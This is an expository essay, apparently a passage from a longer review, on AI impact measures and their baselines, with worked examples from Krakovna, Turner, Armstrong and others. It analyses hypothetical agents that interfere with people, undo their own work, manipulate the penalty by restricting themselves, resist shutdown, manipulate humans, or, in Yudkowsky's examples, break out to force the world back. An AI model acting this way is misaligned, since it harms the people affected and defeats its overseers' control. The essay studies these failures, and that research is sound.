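The problem with the bubble remains when the auxiliary goals are random. Suppose each goal gives the four states random values between 0 and 1, and that the agent can settle in the best state it can still reach. The best of four states is worth 0.8 on average, and the best of two is worth about 0.67. Bursting the bubble and breaking the vase each leave the agent with two states, so they reduce its average ability by the same amount, about 0.13.

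With a single random goal, there's a 50% chance that the agent gets no penalty for breaking the vase, because the goal may be best met in a state without a vase. With five goals, the chance that none of them protects the vase falls to 1 in 32, or about 3%. This is roughly why a few random goals can protect something even though none of them was written to do so.

The gridworld results therefore show that designers in those worlds didn't have to know which side effect was bad to prevent it. These agents did well without a list of what people care about, so anyone who thinks every impact measure needs one has to explain their success.

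A goal can be random only over the states that somebody has described. If the description doesn't record whether a person is in pain, no goal drawn from it can penalise the agent for causing pain. Random goals also protect things roughly in proportion to how much those things affect the agent's options, which may have little to do with how much people care about them.

The word "random" also means different things in different tests. The SafeLife goal came from an autoencoder, a network that had learned to summarise the agent's surroundings. Turner and colleagues also tried a goal that gave random weights to a shrunken image of the world. It removed 48% of the side effects when yellow cells appeared at random, but did nothing useful when the task was to remove red cells. They suggested that the autoencoder may have provided some structure that random weights lacked. Nobody labelled the images,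 so this structure didn't come from human judgements about the cells, but the results show that an arbitrary goal wasn't always enough.

Turner and colleagues thought one goal worked in SafeLife because destroying patterns makes nearly every goal harder to achieve. If so, more goals should have worked at least as well, as they had in the gridworlds. Instead, the agents did poorly with four or eight, which surprised the researchers. They also suspected that the penalty had accidentally helped the agent learn its task, because the AUP agent learned faster than the unpenalised one once the penalty began. Until someone explains these results, it's hard to know whether one goal would be enough elsewhere.

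### Humans, pigeons and cats

In 2020, Krakovna and Turner discussed how far such measures could go in the comments on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is her LessWrong name). One of her examples was a car that will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. Armstrong commented that this showed the need for "semantic structure", meaning information about what the things in the world are. He wrote that a pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad, but a pigeon going from the road into the air is fine.

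Krakovna disagreed that the example showed this. She thought the deviation measure should distinguish the two cases, and that relative reachability and AUP would do so because hitting a pedestrian removes more options than making a pigeon fly away.

Koen Holtman, who had also worked on measures of lost options, then gave a harder case in which a mobile AI has to drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular ideas about how these lives compare, and he asked whether Krakovna really thought designers could capture those ideas by tuning a few constants in a formula about lost options.

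Holtman's case is harder because every choice is permanent. If the state records only whether each creature is alive, killing *k* of them gets the same relative reachability penalty as breaking *k* vases, 1 − (½)ᵏ. The penalty is 0.5 for killing one human and 0.75 for killing two pigeons, so the AI drives over the human.

Krakovna's reply about lost options works better if the state records more about people than about pigeons. Suppose it lists fifteen things the person might be doing, all of which the AI could bring about, plus being dead. Killing the person then rules out fifteen sixteenths of all states, for a penalty of about 0.94. Killing four pigeons has the same penalty, and killing five has a higher one, about 0.97. But most people would want the AI to spare the person however many pigeons were on the road.

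Turner replied to Holtman that he saw at least two purposes for impact measures. One was to stop catastrophic power-seeking by very capable AI, and the other was to penalise undesirable side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He considered the second "a lost cause" without the first, at least for a superhuman agent, so he mostly worked on the first.

He thought that if there was a clean way to stop power-seeking, it wouldn't require semantic structure. He also thought a measure could make a lot of progress on side effects without it, and cited the SafeLife results. But he conceded that fully solving the side-effect problem would require it, because some comparisons, such as pigeons against cats, depend on values, and some effects are too far from the agent to change what it can do. For example, an AUP agent would get no penalty for breaking a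 vase on the other side of the planet.

Krakovna clarified that she wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible, but agreed that "it's unlikely we can get away without it". She thought an agent might learn much of it without explicit human input, for example by observing how people have arranged the world. Designers could then use what it learned to weight states, such as those in which the pigeons or cats are alive. A year later, on AXRP, she described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", which aims to capture a general rule about what people don't want.

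Holtman agreed that stopping power-seeking should need less semantic structure, but thought he and Turner might disagree about how much. In his view, power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more agents with different goals interact, so researchers need models with at least two agents. Turner thought the simplest workable design would only have to stop the AI from gaining much power for itself.

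Holtman also questioned what counts as a measure that uses no human input. If designers define a bad impact as anything that makes the owner press a "do not like" button, the signal is a single bit, but it depends on everything the owner knows and cares about. He thought the same was true of a rule against moving too far from the current state of the world. That rule contains very little information in a toy world, but people have spent thousands of years arranging the real world to suit themselves, so there the rule relies on information about what they value.

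## How each choice of baseline fails

People keep changing the world after an AI starts work. Choosing a baseline means deciding which of those changes should count against the AI, and each of the three baselines gets some of them wrong.

### The starting state and the sushi belt

The starting-state baseline is the easiest to use, because the designer only has to record the state of the world when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues say it works well when only the agent causes change.

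Suppose a robot has ten steps to cross a sushi restaurant and earns 1 for reaching the other side. A conveyor belt is carrying a dish towards a customer, who will eat it at step 4. For simplicity, λ is 0.1 and the deviation is 1 at every step when the dish is gone. The dish is then gone for seven steps, from step 4 to step 10.

score for leaving the customer alone = 1 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.3

score for taking the dish off the belt = 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 1.0

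So the robot takes the customer's food away. A smaller λ doesn't help, because even at 0.01 the robot scores 1.0 for taking the dish and 0.93 for leaving it. This is interference, in which an agent stops changes it didn't cause to keep the world close to the baseline.

In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi gridworld, the agent could move the dish without taking extra steps. Agents that used relative reachability or AUP with the starting-state baseline removed the dish and scored 0 for behaviour. With either inaction baseline, they scored close to 1.

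The penalty based only on returning to the baseline didn't cause interference, but that was because it was always at its maximum, as it was in the world with the box.

Turner and colleagues found the same problem in their pallet world, where an AUP agent with a starting-state baseline stopped the pallet before it reached the person. They also point out that this baseline can penalise an agent because the hands of a clock have moved.

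Shah's method of inferring people's preferences from the state of a room also uses that state as its baseline, so Krakovna and colleagues expect it to make an agent interfere with changes that happen on their own.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference exactly. If an agent rewarded only for low impact can score higher with some policy than with the default policy, such as doing nothing, it has an incentive to interfere. An agent with no task and no such incentive would let things happen.

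Their agent earns a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. Suppose the only states are "dish on the belt" and "dish eaten", and the agent considers them equally likely as future tasks. While the dish is on the belt, the agent can still reach either state, but once the customer has eaten it, the agent can reach only "dish eaten". With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus after the first step is 0.495 if the agent lets the customer eat and about 0.985 if it keeps the dish from her. By their formula, the agent has a reason to interfere unless it thinks "dish eaten" is at least 100 times as likely as "dish on the belt" to be its next task.

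### Doing nothing since the start

The initial inaction baseline removes this incentive. The customer would have eaten the dish even if the robot had done nothing, so the missing dish no longer counts as a deviation. The robot now scores 1.0 for leaving her alone and, if the measure counts any difference from the baseline, 0.3 for taking the dish.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues proves that a version of this baseline works when nothing happens by chance. They imagine a second agent, the reference agent, which has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if the reference agent could have completed it too. If the real agent would need *n* steps to complete the task and the reference agent would need *m*, the credit is:

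credit = γ^max(n, m)

Since max(n, m) is at least *m*, the credit is at most γᵐ. The real agent would get γᵐ by doing nothing, because it would then be in the same position as the reference agent. So it can't gain by keeping the dish from the customer.

In tests on the sushi belt, an agent interfered once in every episode (one run through the task) without the reference agent and never with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, which is more practical in larger worlds, adding the reference agent reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.05 interferences per episode.

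The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%.

If the baseline is an average over all possible outcomes, the vase counts as 90% intact. When the person does knock it over, catching it brings the room closer to this average, so the agent again has a reason to interfere. The designers need to know what would have happened on this particular occasion. In a simulation they can rerun the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it's unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

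Another problem is that the agent is always compared with a world that no longer exists. Any change it has made, intended or not, counts against it at every later step, so it has a reason to reverse those changes. It might even undo its task, for example by putting a vase it has just rescued back on a conveyor belt.

Yudkowsky raised an extreme version of this problem in 2012, in the comments on Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Armstrong wanted an AI to measure its effects using a coarse description of the world. Yudkowsky predicted that the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back to roughly where it would have been without the AI.

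The first reply was probably from Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong had thanked for his help with the post. He shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but thought the objection failed, because the AI can always do nothing. If its task reward is never more than 1 and doing nothing gives a penalty of 0, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. A plan that involves covering the planet in nanotechnology should have a penalty far above 1, if the measure detects it.

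Yudkowsky answered that even an AI that always did nothing could choose among the behaviours its designers counted as nothing, for example by varying the exact timing of its display to serve its other goals. He also described an AI that correctly answers a question about a computer program. The person reading the answer sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

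The other commenter replied that the AI measures impact by its own predictions, and one sneeze hardly changes the predicted chance of a hurricane. This is a good answer to the hurricane example, but it doesn't cover effects that an AI can predict. Yudkowsky gave another example, in which the AI's answer leads a researcher to leave their partner, and the AI then goes to extreme lengths to reunite the couple.

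The do-nothing reply works best before the AI has acted. Suppose it gives the answer and only then learns that the couple has split up. Doing nothing, which leaves them apart, might now have a penalty of 50, while forcing them back together has a penalty of 20. The AI therefore interferes in their lives. An AI that foresaw the split could refuse to answer, but this requires it to foresee every large effect.

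The commenter suggested limiting the comparison to one hour, during which everything in the machine except the answer would be destroyed, and reading the answer afterwards. The AI would then have no reason to care about the couple. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure added, since a goal that ended after an hour seemed to have the same effect. The commenter described it as a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box, and doubted that Armstrong could get a more generally useful version.

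### Doing nothing for one step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline so that an agent would get the penalty for an action only once, when it acts. Each new comparison starts from the current state of the world, which includes the split couple, so the AI gains nothing by reuniting them. An agent that does nothing always gets a penalty of 0.

Many effects take time to appear. If a robot drops a vase from a high balcony, a measure that depends only on whether the vase is whole will register no impact while the vase is still falling.

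| Step | The actual world | The world if the robot had done nothing at this step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot lets go, vase is whole | Vase is whole, in the robot's hands | 0 |
| 2 | Vase is falling | Vase is falling | 0 |
| 3 | Vase is falling | Vase is falling | 0 |
| 4 | Vase breaks on the ground | Vase breaks on the ground | 0 |

By the time the vase breaks, doing nothing leads to a broken vase too. The robot gets no penalty at any step. Inaction rollouts catch the vase as follows:

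1. At step 1, the robot predicts what will happen if it lets go and then does nothing. The vase falls and breaks.
2. It also predicts what will happen if it does nothing at step 1 and continues to do nothing. The vase stays in its hands.
3. It compares the predictions and gets a penalty for letting go, because the vase is broken in one and whole in the other.
4. At step 2, both predictions start with a falling vase and end with a broken one, so there is no further penalty.

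The size of the penalty depends on how the designers compare the two predictions. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step but give later steps less weight. If each step's weight is 0.99 times the previous one's, the penalty for letting go of this vase is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If the vase took 300 steps to break, the penalty would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, even though the damage would be the same.

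Turner and colleagues compare the predictions at a single future moment, nine steps ahead in their tests. This is simpler, but it misses anything that happens later. Naiff and Goel list choosing a long enough window as one of the main difficulties with this baseline. The length hardly mattered in a gridworld with 20-step episodes, but an AI advising a government on pensions would need a window of decades.

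Rollouts also give the agent no reason to stop a delayed effect once it has been penalized for starting it, even if the agent could do so just by closing a door.

A more basic difficulty is that doing nothing can be dangerous, as it was for the AI driving on the winding road, or on a highway in Lindner and colleagues' version. If the AI has a 90% chance of losing its abilities when it stops steering, AUP gives it a penalty of 9 for keeping the car on the road, the same penalty as for disabling the off switch in the earlier example.

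If the measure counts only losses, it doesn't penalize steering, but it doesn't penalize spilling the coffee either. The initial inaction baseline can fail in the same way if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, since doing nothing from that moment also leads to a crash.

Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a policy known to be safe. An expert could design one for driving, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. They call finding such a policy an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for tasks like driving.

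The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues instead argues that a baseline should represent what happens by default, even if the default is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. This makes sense when somebody else is about to knock over a vase, but less sense for the car, which crashes only because the AI that took the wheel has stopped steering. The paper leaves the choice of default policy to future work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in 2026, still defines AUP by comparison with one designated baseline action.

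Rollouts create a new problem when an action is safe only if the agent follows it up. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot jumps across a gap, planning to land on its feet. The rollout simulates the robot doing nothing after it jumps, not even preparing to land, so it predicts a bad fall. The robot gets a penalty for a fall that wouldn't happen and may avoid jumping altogether.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the rollout should follow a different policy, such as the one the agent is using. The rollout would then include the landing, but the definition would be circular, because the penalty would depend on the agent's policy, and the agent chooses its policy partly to avoid the penalty.

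Naiff and Goel similarly suggest that the agent could choose a whole plan for the next several steps, which would be compared with doing nothing for the same period. The jump and the landing would then be evaluated together. But within that period the agent would again have a reason to undo its work, and the measure would still miss effects that appear later. They think this might be an acceptable compromise.

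### Paying to limit its own choices

In 2020 Armstrong showed that an agent using the stepwise baseline can be inconsistent over time, which means that it would give up reward to restrict what it can do later. Others could exploit this by collecting that reward without giving the agent anything useful.

His example uses AUP with one auxiliary goal. A robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button, and the auxiliary goal is to stand on a red one. The direct route to the blue button is eight squares long. It starts and ends seven squares from the red button and passes within three squares of it.

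Armstrong's robot can also ban itself from moving south. Suppose the red button is three squares south of the middle of the route, the discount factor is 0.9, λ is 1, the reward for the blue button is 1, and the ban lasts 12 turns. (These numbers are for illustration, and the totals leave out any discounting of the blue reward and the penalties.)

The robot's ability to achieve the auxiliary goal is 0.9ⁿ when it is *n* squares from the red button, which is about 0.48 at the start of the route and 0.73 at the closest point. Walking towards the red button raises the ability by 0.25, and walking away lowers it by the same amount. AUP counts both changes, so the total penalty is about 0.50 and the robot's score is 0.50.

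If the robot imposes the ban first, it can reach the red button in 15 turns at the earliest, by waiting above the button until the ban ends and then moving three squares south. Its ability drops from 0.48 to 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, a penalty of 0.27. After that, walking to the blue button has no penalty, because from any square on the route the robot could still reach the red button at the same moment. When the ban ends, it is standing on the blue button and has no reason to move. Its score is about 0.73.

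| Plan | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the blue button | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Impose the ban, then walk | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

The ban is worth about 0.23 to the robot, so the robot would give up to that much to get it, even though the ban only stops it from going to the red button, which it never wanted to do. By getting the ban, the robot manipulates the comparison that the penalty depends on.

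One reply to Armstrong was that AUP normally gives an agent a fixed reward for each action in each state, and agents with such rewards are usually consistent over time. The inconsistency appears because the description of the world leaves out the ban. If the designers included it, the robot would be consistent, but its reward would depend on whether it had restricted itself, and it would still have a reason to impose the ban.

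Turner thought the example pointed to a key problem in measuring impact, though he added that it can sometimes be good for an agent to limit its own power. Armstrong also showed that changing the baseline doesn't fix the problem. The other two baselines compare the robot's ability with that of a robot still seven squares from the red button. The real robot would therefore give up some reward to make sure it could never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

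### What the tests compare

Both main sets of gridworld tests included agents that differed only in their baseline. The table gives the results for agents using relative reachability or AUP.

| Test | Run by | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Krakovna and colleagues | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pallet moving towards a person | Turner and colleagues | Fails | Passes | Passes |
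| Rescued vase | Krakovna and colleagues | Passes | Usually fails | Passes |
| Rescued vase | Turner and colleagues | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Off switch | Krakovna and colleagues | Passes | Passes if the measure counts gains | Not tested |
| Off switch | Turner and colleagues | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The groups got opposite results for the starting-state baseline and the off switch, probably because they chose λ differently. In Turner and colleagues' test, the agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, higher than their default. Krakovna and colleagues picked λ using the hidden score.

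The stepwise baseline passed every test that researchers gave it here, but these worlds had no cars to steer, no jumps, and no harm that appeared hundreds of steps later. In their first paper, Krakovna and colleagues favoured it for penalties that also cover reversible changes. By 2020 they recommended initial inaction instead, because of delayed effects like the open door. This table includes the failures that the tests left out:

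| Failure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops changes that others cause | Yes | Only where chance events matter | No |
| Agent pushes the world back after its own effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure misses delayed effects | Only after the agent stops | Only after the agent stops | Yes, and rollouts fix this only partly |
| Doing nothing may be unsafe | No | Sometimes | Often, in tasks like driving |
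| Measure misjudges actions that need a follow-up | No | No | Yes, with rollouts |
| Agent pays to limit its own choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Which failures depend on human values

Most of these failures would trouble designers whatever their values. The aliens in Arbital's thought experiment, for example, want an AI that avoids big effects on their own world. They would be as unhappy as humans with an AI that missed everything that happened more than nine steps later, froze in the middle of every predicted jump, gave something up to limit choices it would never make, or used nanotechnology to hide the effects of its answers.

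These failures show that the formula is difficult to get right, but they are weak evidence that low impact is value-laden or as hard as alignment. A designer who knew everything about what people value could still choose a rollout that is too short.

Other failures depend more on what people want. Defining a safe way to drive requires some information about people, but a driving policy mostly needs driving skill, and almost anyone would agree that the car shouldn't crash.

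Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline assumes something about where people's preferences show up. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged the world well. Initial inaction assumes that processes already under way, such as the customer's wait for her sushi, will arrange it well if the agent doesn't interfere. Stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does.

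None of these assumptions requires a list of what people care about, but each is a claim about human beings that can be wrong. Suppose the customer is allergic to something in the dish and doesn't know it. Under the starting-state baseline, the robot still scores 0.3 for leaving her alone and 1.0 for taking the dish away, but people would now want it to take the dish. Under initial inaction, it scores 1.0 for letting her eat.

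## When undoing an effect is wanted and when it is not

Offsetting is when a robot undoes an effect of its own action to lower its penalty. For example, a robot might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. People would call this absurd. But a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, which also undoes an effect of its own action. A good impact measure has to discourage the robot from putting the vase back and encourage it to close the door.

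### The belt and the door

Suppose the robot has ten steps and earns a reward of 1 for taking the vase off the belt. If it does nothing, the vase falls off the end and breaks at step 3. λ is 0.1, and the deviation is 1 at each step where the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the vase in the comparison world is broken from step 3 onwards. A robot that rescues the vase and then leaves it alone therefore deviates from the baseline for eight steps. If the robot instead puts the vase back so that the vase breaks at step 4, the two worlds differ only at step 3.

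rescue and leave alone = 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.2

rescue and put back = 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9

A smaller λ narrows the gap but can't reverse it, because the robot already has its reward and is penalized for every further step the vase stays whole.

The stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts reverses the order. When the robot takes the vase off the belt, it compares two predictions, a whole vase if it acts and a broken one if it doesn't, and gets a penalty of 0.1. If it then leaves the vase alone, it gets no further penalty and scores 0.9. If it puts the vase back, the prediction changes from whole to broken, which adds another penalty of 0.1, and it scores 0.8.

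The door example comes from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. A robot has to open the door to leave for the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside the house. With the same numbers, suppose getting to the shop is worth 1, the wind breaks the vase at step 3, and an open door does not matter in itself.

| What the robot does | Initial inaction | Stepwise with rollouts | What people want |
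|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and leaves it alone | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |
| Leaves the door open | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |
| Closes the door | 1.0 | 0.8 | Yes |

In both cases, the initial inaction baseline favours undoing the effect and the stepwise baseline favours leaving it alone, so each gives the right result in only one. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot has already received its penalty for the broken vase by the time it could close the door, so closing the door counts only as a new change. If the measure counts only losses, closing the door carries no penalty, but the robot gains nothing by doing so and will skip it to save a step.

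Krakovna gave a more dangerous example in 2020. A car is rewarded for driving along a straight road to its destination. Once it has accelerated, it keeps moving unless it brakes, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead of it at a red light. Let *p* be the penalty, after multiplying by λ, for a prediction in which the pedestrian dies. The car gets this penalty when it accelerates, because the rollout assumes it will do nothing afterwards.

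- Staying parked scores 0.
- Accelerating and running the red light scores 1 − p.
- Accelerating, braking at the light and driving on scores 1 − 2p if the measure counts any change, because braking alters the default outcome.

If p is less than 1, the car runs over the pedestrian, and if p is more than 1, it never sets off. No value of λ makes it both drive and brake. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive, so the car has a reason to stop at the light. A measure that removes all offsetting also removes this reason.

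### Krakovna's tradeoff and her repairs

Krakovna described this as a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and preventing bad offsetting. The stepwise baseline starts a new comparison after every action, which prevents bad offsetting but also means it stops tracking effects the agent has set in motion. The starting-state baseline avoids the tradeoff because the vase was whole at the start in both examples, but it leads to interference.

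In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues treated offsetting, or undoing an effect, simply as a bad incentive. By 2020 Krakovna thought that undoing an effect is bad if the effect is part of the task's objective and good if it was only a means to it. On this view, an agent whose task is to rescue a vase should not break it afterwards, but an agent that opens a door to get to the shop should close it again.

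Her main repair keeps the initial inaction baseline, allows all offsetting, and relies on the task reward to protect the effects that matter. The robot on the belt misbehaves because it gets a one-off payment for taking the vase off. If it got 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, its scores would be:

rescue and leave alone = 10 − 0.8 = 9.2

rescue and put back = 3 − 0.1 = 2.9

do nothing = 2

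There is good evidence that the original reward was badly written. Krakovna said on AXRP that in her first version of this test world, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back, which she called a bit of a hack. On this view, preventing bad offsetting is "the reward function's job", because the reward is supposed to specify what finishing the task means.

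The size of the reward matters, though. If the designers spread the original reward of 1 over the ten steps, the robot would get 0.1 for each step with a whole vase and lose 0.1 for each step that differed from the baseline, and all three plans would score 0.2. The repair works only if the reward for each wanted consequence is larger than the penalty for it, so designers need a rough idea of how heavily the measure will penalise what they want. This is easy to estimate for one vase but harder for a cancer cure, where the penalty would grow with every survivor and everything the survivors went on to do.

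If designers can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. When the robot takes the vase off the belt and gets its reward of 1, the comparison world restarts from that moment, with the vase off the belt. Leaving the vase alone then adds no further penalty, while putting it back so that it breaks at step 4 adds a penalty of 0.1 for each of the remaining seven steps. The shopping robot gets its reward only at the shop, so until then the comparison world still has a closed door.

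This requires rewards to be rare and given only for real success. Each small reward for progress along the way makes whatever the agent has done so far part of the baseline, so rewarding it at every step would produce the stepwise baseline again.

The timing of effects also matters. Suppose the shopping robot reaches the shop at step 2 and the wind starts at step 3. The restarted baseline then contains an open door and soon a broken vase. Krakovna therefore kept inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task, to penalize the robot for damage still to come. On AXRP she said that restarting the baseline felt "a bit hacky" and that she didn't have a good answer.

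### Three objections and a causal graph

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to rewarding every state in which the task stays done.

1. The reward can also pay for harm. If it is large enough to stop the agent undoing its work, it may be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the work done. Suppose the only place the robot can put the vase blocks a fire exit, and this counts as a further deviation of 1. The robot earns 1 per step for the whole vase and loses only another 0.1 per step for the exit, so it leaves the exit blocked.
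2. Many tasks have no finished state. An AI that trades shares or controls a building's heating earns reward continuously, so there is no moment after which the task "stays done".
3. The agent gets a new reason to avoid shutdown. With a one-off reward, a robot that has rescued the vase has nothing left to earn. At 1 per step, being switched off after step 4 costs it six points, so any penalty that is supposed to protect the off switch has to outweigh those six points as well.

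The last objection seems the most serious, because impact penalties are meant to prevent behaviours such as avoiding shutdown. Designers could weaken this objection by giving the robot a single reward at the end that depends only on whether the vase is whole, even if somebody has switched the robot off. However, they would have to fix the end time in advance, and the robot might still guard the vase against its owner.

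Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline. They used their causal graph to sketch one under which the agent may not interfere with the goal's children (the nodes that the goal directly causes) but may undo anything else.

In the belt example, the goal is "vase off the belt" and its child is "vase whole", so the robot has to leave the vase alone. In the door example, the goal is "robot at the shop". The open door is a cause of the goal and the broken vase is an effect of the open door, so neither is a child of the goal and the robot may close the door. The graph gives the right answer in both cases. The rule would presumably also have to cover the effects of the goal's children, or the AI could leave patients cured but undo what they did next.

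A nuclear power plant is a harder case. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, had proposed it as a test for impact measures, and Krakovna discussed it with him. An AI builds the plant, which produces electricity and pollution, and people want the AI to clean up the pollution. If the goal in the graph is "plant running", both the electricity and the pollution are children of the goal, so the AI is not allowed to interfere with either.

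The designers could change the goal to "homes have electricity". The plant is then a cause of the goal, the pollution is a separate effect of the plant, and the AI may clean up the pollution. But the physics of the plant gives no reason to choose one goal over the other. The designers would choose the new goal because they know that people want the plant for its electricity.

### Whether other measures avoid the problem

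So far, the deviation has counted any difference in the vase. Some measures of lost options do better. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested the rescue in a gridworld. The penalties that worked with the initial inaction baseline were mainly those that count only losses and don't discount states by how long they take to reach. A robot with a whole vase can still break it, so it can still reach every state that was reachable from the baseline. The rescue therefore has no penalty, and the robot gains nothing by undoing it.

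The same measure also gives the agent a reason to close the door and to brake at the red light, because if the wind breaks the vase or the car kills the pedestrian, the agent permanently loses states that it could have reached from the baseline. This combination gets all three examples right without any information about which effects belong to the task.

However, it gets these examples right only because the wanted effect keeps options open and the unwanted effects close them off. Suppose a robot waiter earns a reward of 1 for bringing a dish from the kitchen, and the customer will eat it at step 4. If the robot had done nothing, the dish would still be in the kitchen at step 10. Once the customer eats, no state that contains the dish can be reached. Counting this as a deviation of 1, as before, the robot scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if it lets her eat and 1.0 if it delivers the dish, collects its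 reward and takes the dish away again. The measure treats the meal like the vase in the draught, as a loss that the robot can still prevent.

The measure also misses reversible harm. If the AI could clean up the power plant's pollution at any time, no state is out of reach, so the measure gives it no reason to do the cleanup. Krakovna had suspected such a tradeoff from the beginning. In a post for the Future of Life Institute (2018), she wrote that people may care about some effects that don't reduce future options, and that including them might bring back "overcompensation", an early name for offsetting.

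Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks method compares the agent with a reference agent that does nothing. It is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same environment. In deterministic environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline.

The method therefore also rewards the robot for breaking the vase it saved from the belt. Suppose the possible future tasks are "whole vase" and "broken vase", equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot gets credit only for tasks that the reference agent could also complete. This filter stops the robot from taking sushi away from a customer, but because the reference agent let the vase break, it also removes any credit for "whole vase". If the robot keeps the vase whole and would need five steps to break it, its bonus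 is half of 0.99⁵, or about 0.48. If the vase is already broken, its bonus is 0.50.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this method on interference and ordinary side effects, where it did well, but not on offsetting. In one world, the agent had to collect two coins with two boxes in the way, and an agent without the bonus pushed both boxes into positions from which it couldn't recover them. The exact version caused no side effects, and a neural-network approximation caused about 0.5 per run. With three coins and three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory, and the approximation caused about 1 side effect per run, compared with 3 without the bonus.

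Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, proposed distance-impact penalties, whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel give the rule for each step, in which d is the distance from the baseline:

penalty for a step = γ × d(next state, baseline) − d(current state, baseline)

When γ is 1, each step's first term cancels the next step's second term, leaving only the final distance. On the belt with the initial inaction baseline, the robot loses 0.1 at step 3, when the rescued vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, and regains it at step 4 if it lets the vase break. Putting the vase back scores 1.0 and leaving it alone scores 0.9, so the wrong action still scores higher, but by 0.1 instead of 0.7.

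This lets Krakovna's main repair work with a smaller reward, since anything above 0.1 for a vase that is whole at the end is now enough. Opening a door and closing it again carries no penalty, as people would want. But a robot could also block a busy doorway all day without penalty, as long as it moved before the end. Griffin and colleagues' gridworld experiments showed that the penalties can prevent side effects while letting the agent finish its task. This is useful, but the penalties don't specify which final effects the agent should keep.

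The more recent *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a single designated baseline action, which probably gives an agent no more reason to close the door than the stepwise baseline did.

### The task or people's values

Researchers disagree about whether telling good offsetting from bad needs human values or only a correct account of the task.

The best argument that a correct description of the task is enough is that designers have to provide one anyway. Krakovna and colleagues accept that a task reward can't list everything the agent should avoid, but they think it can reasonably specify which effects are part of the job. For the shopping robot, the designers only have to leave the open door out of the description of success, without mentioning wind, burglars or vases, and the penalty gives the robot a reason to close the door. This requires information about one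 job, which is much less than a theory of what people value.

The best opposing argument, which underlies Yudkowsky's cancer example, is that people usually set a task for the sake of what happens after it. Filan raised this with Krakovna, using the examples of curing cancer and inventing the internet, where it seems very hard to write all the good consequences into a reward. She agreed that this was difficult, and said separating such consequences from side effects might need some information about human preferences.

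In an online discussion about cleaning up after an AI, one participant argued that if an AI had already done enormous damage by turning the Earth into diamond mines, a low-impact AI ought to clean up, so a measure that discourages this must be flawed. Another replied that the AI would also have changed people's brains, since they now know that it exists. Anyone who wants the nitrogen in the air restored but not people's memories is relying on values.

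The argument from values seems stronger for large tasks. A correct account of the nuclear plant task has to include what people want the plant for, so it contains values. The account of the door task is so short that it hardly matters whether people call its content values. Neither case suggests that designers need an account of everything people value.

A general rule based on time would not spare designers from listing the consequences they want. Naiff and Goel think that short-term offsetting is often good, but that reversing old changes is dangerous because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. For example, if an AI built a bridge ten years ago, people have since bought houses on the far side. This is sensible advice, but the robot on the belt undoes its work within two steps, which is unwanted, and people might want an AI to clean up pollution decades later.

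Another candidate rule is for the AI to leave alone whatever people choose to do in response to its work. This would preserve the customer's meal, the cured patients' longer lives and whatever people built on the internet, but it would also leave alone a burglary by someone who walks in through the open door. A comment under *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* pointed out a worse problem, which is that an agent with no penalty for how humans react has an incentive to bring about its effects by manipulating them.

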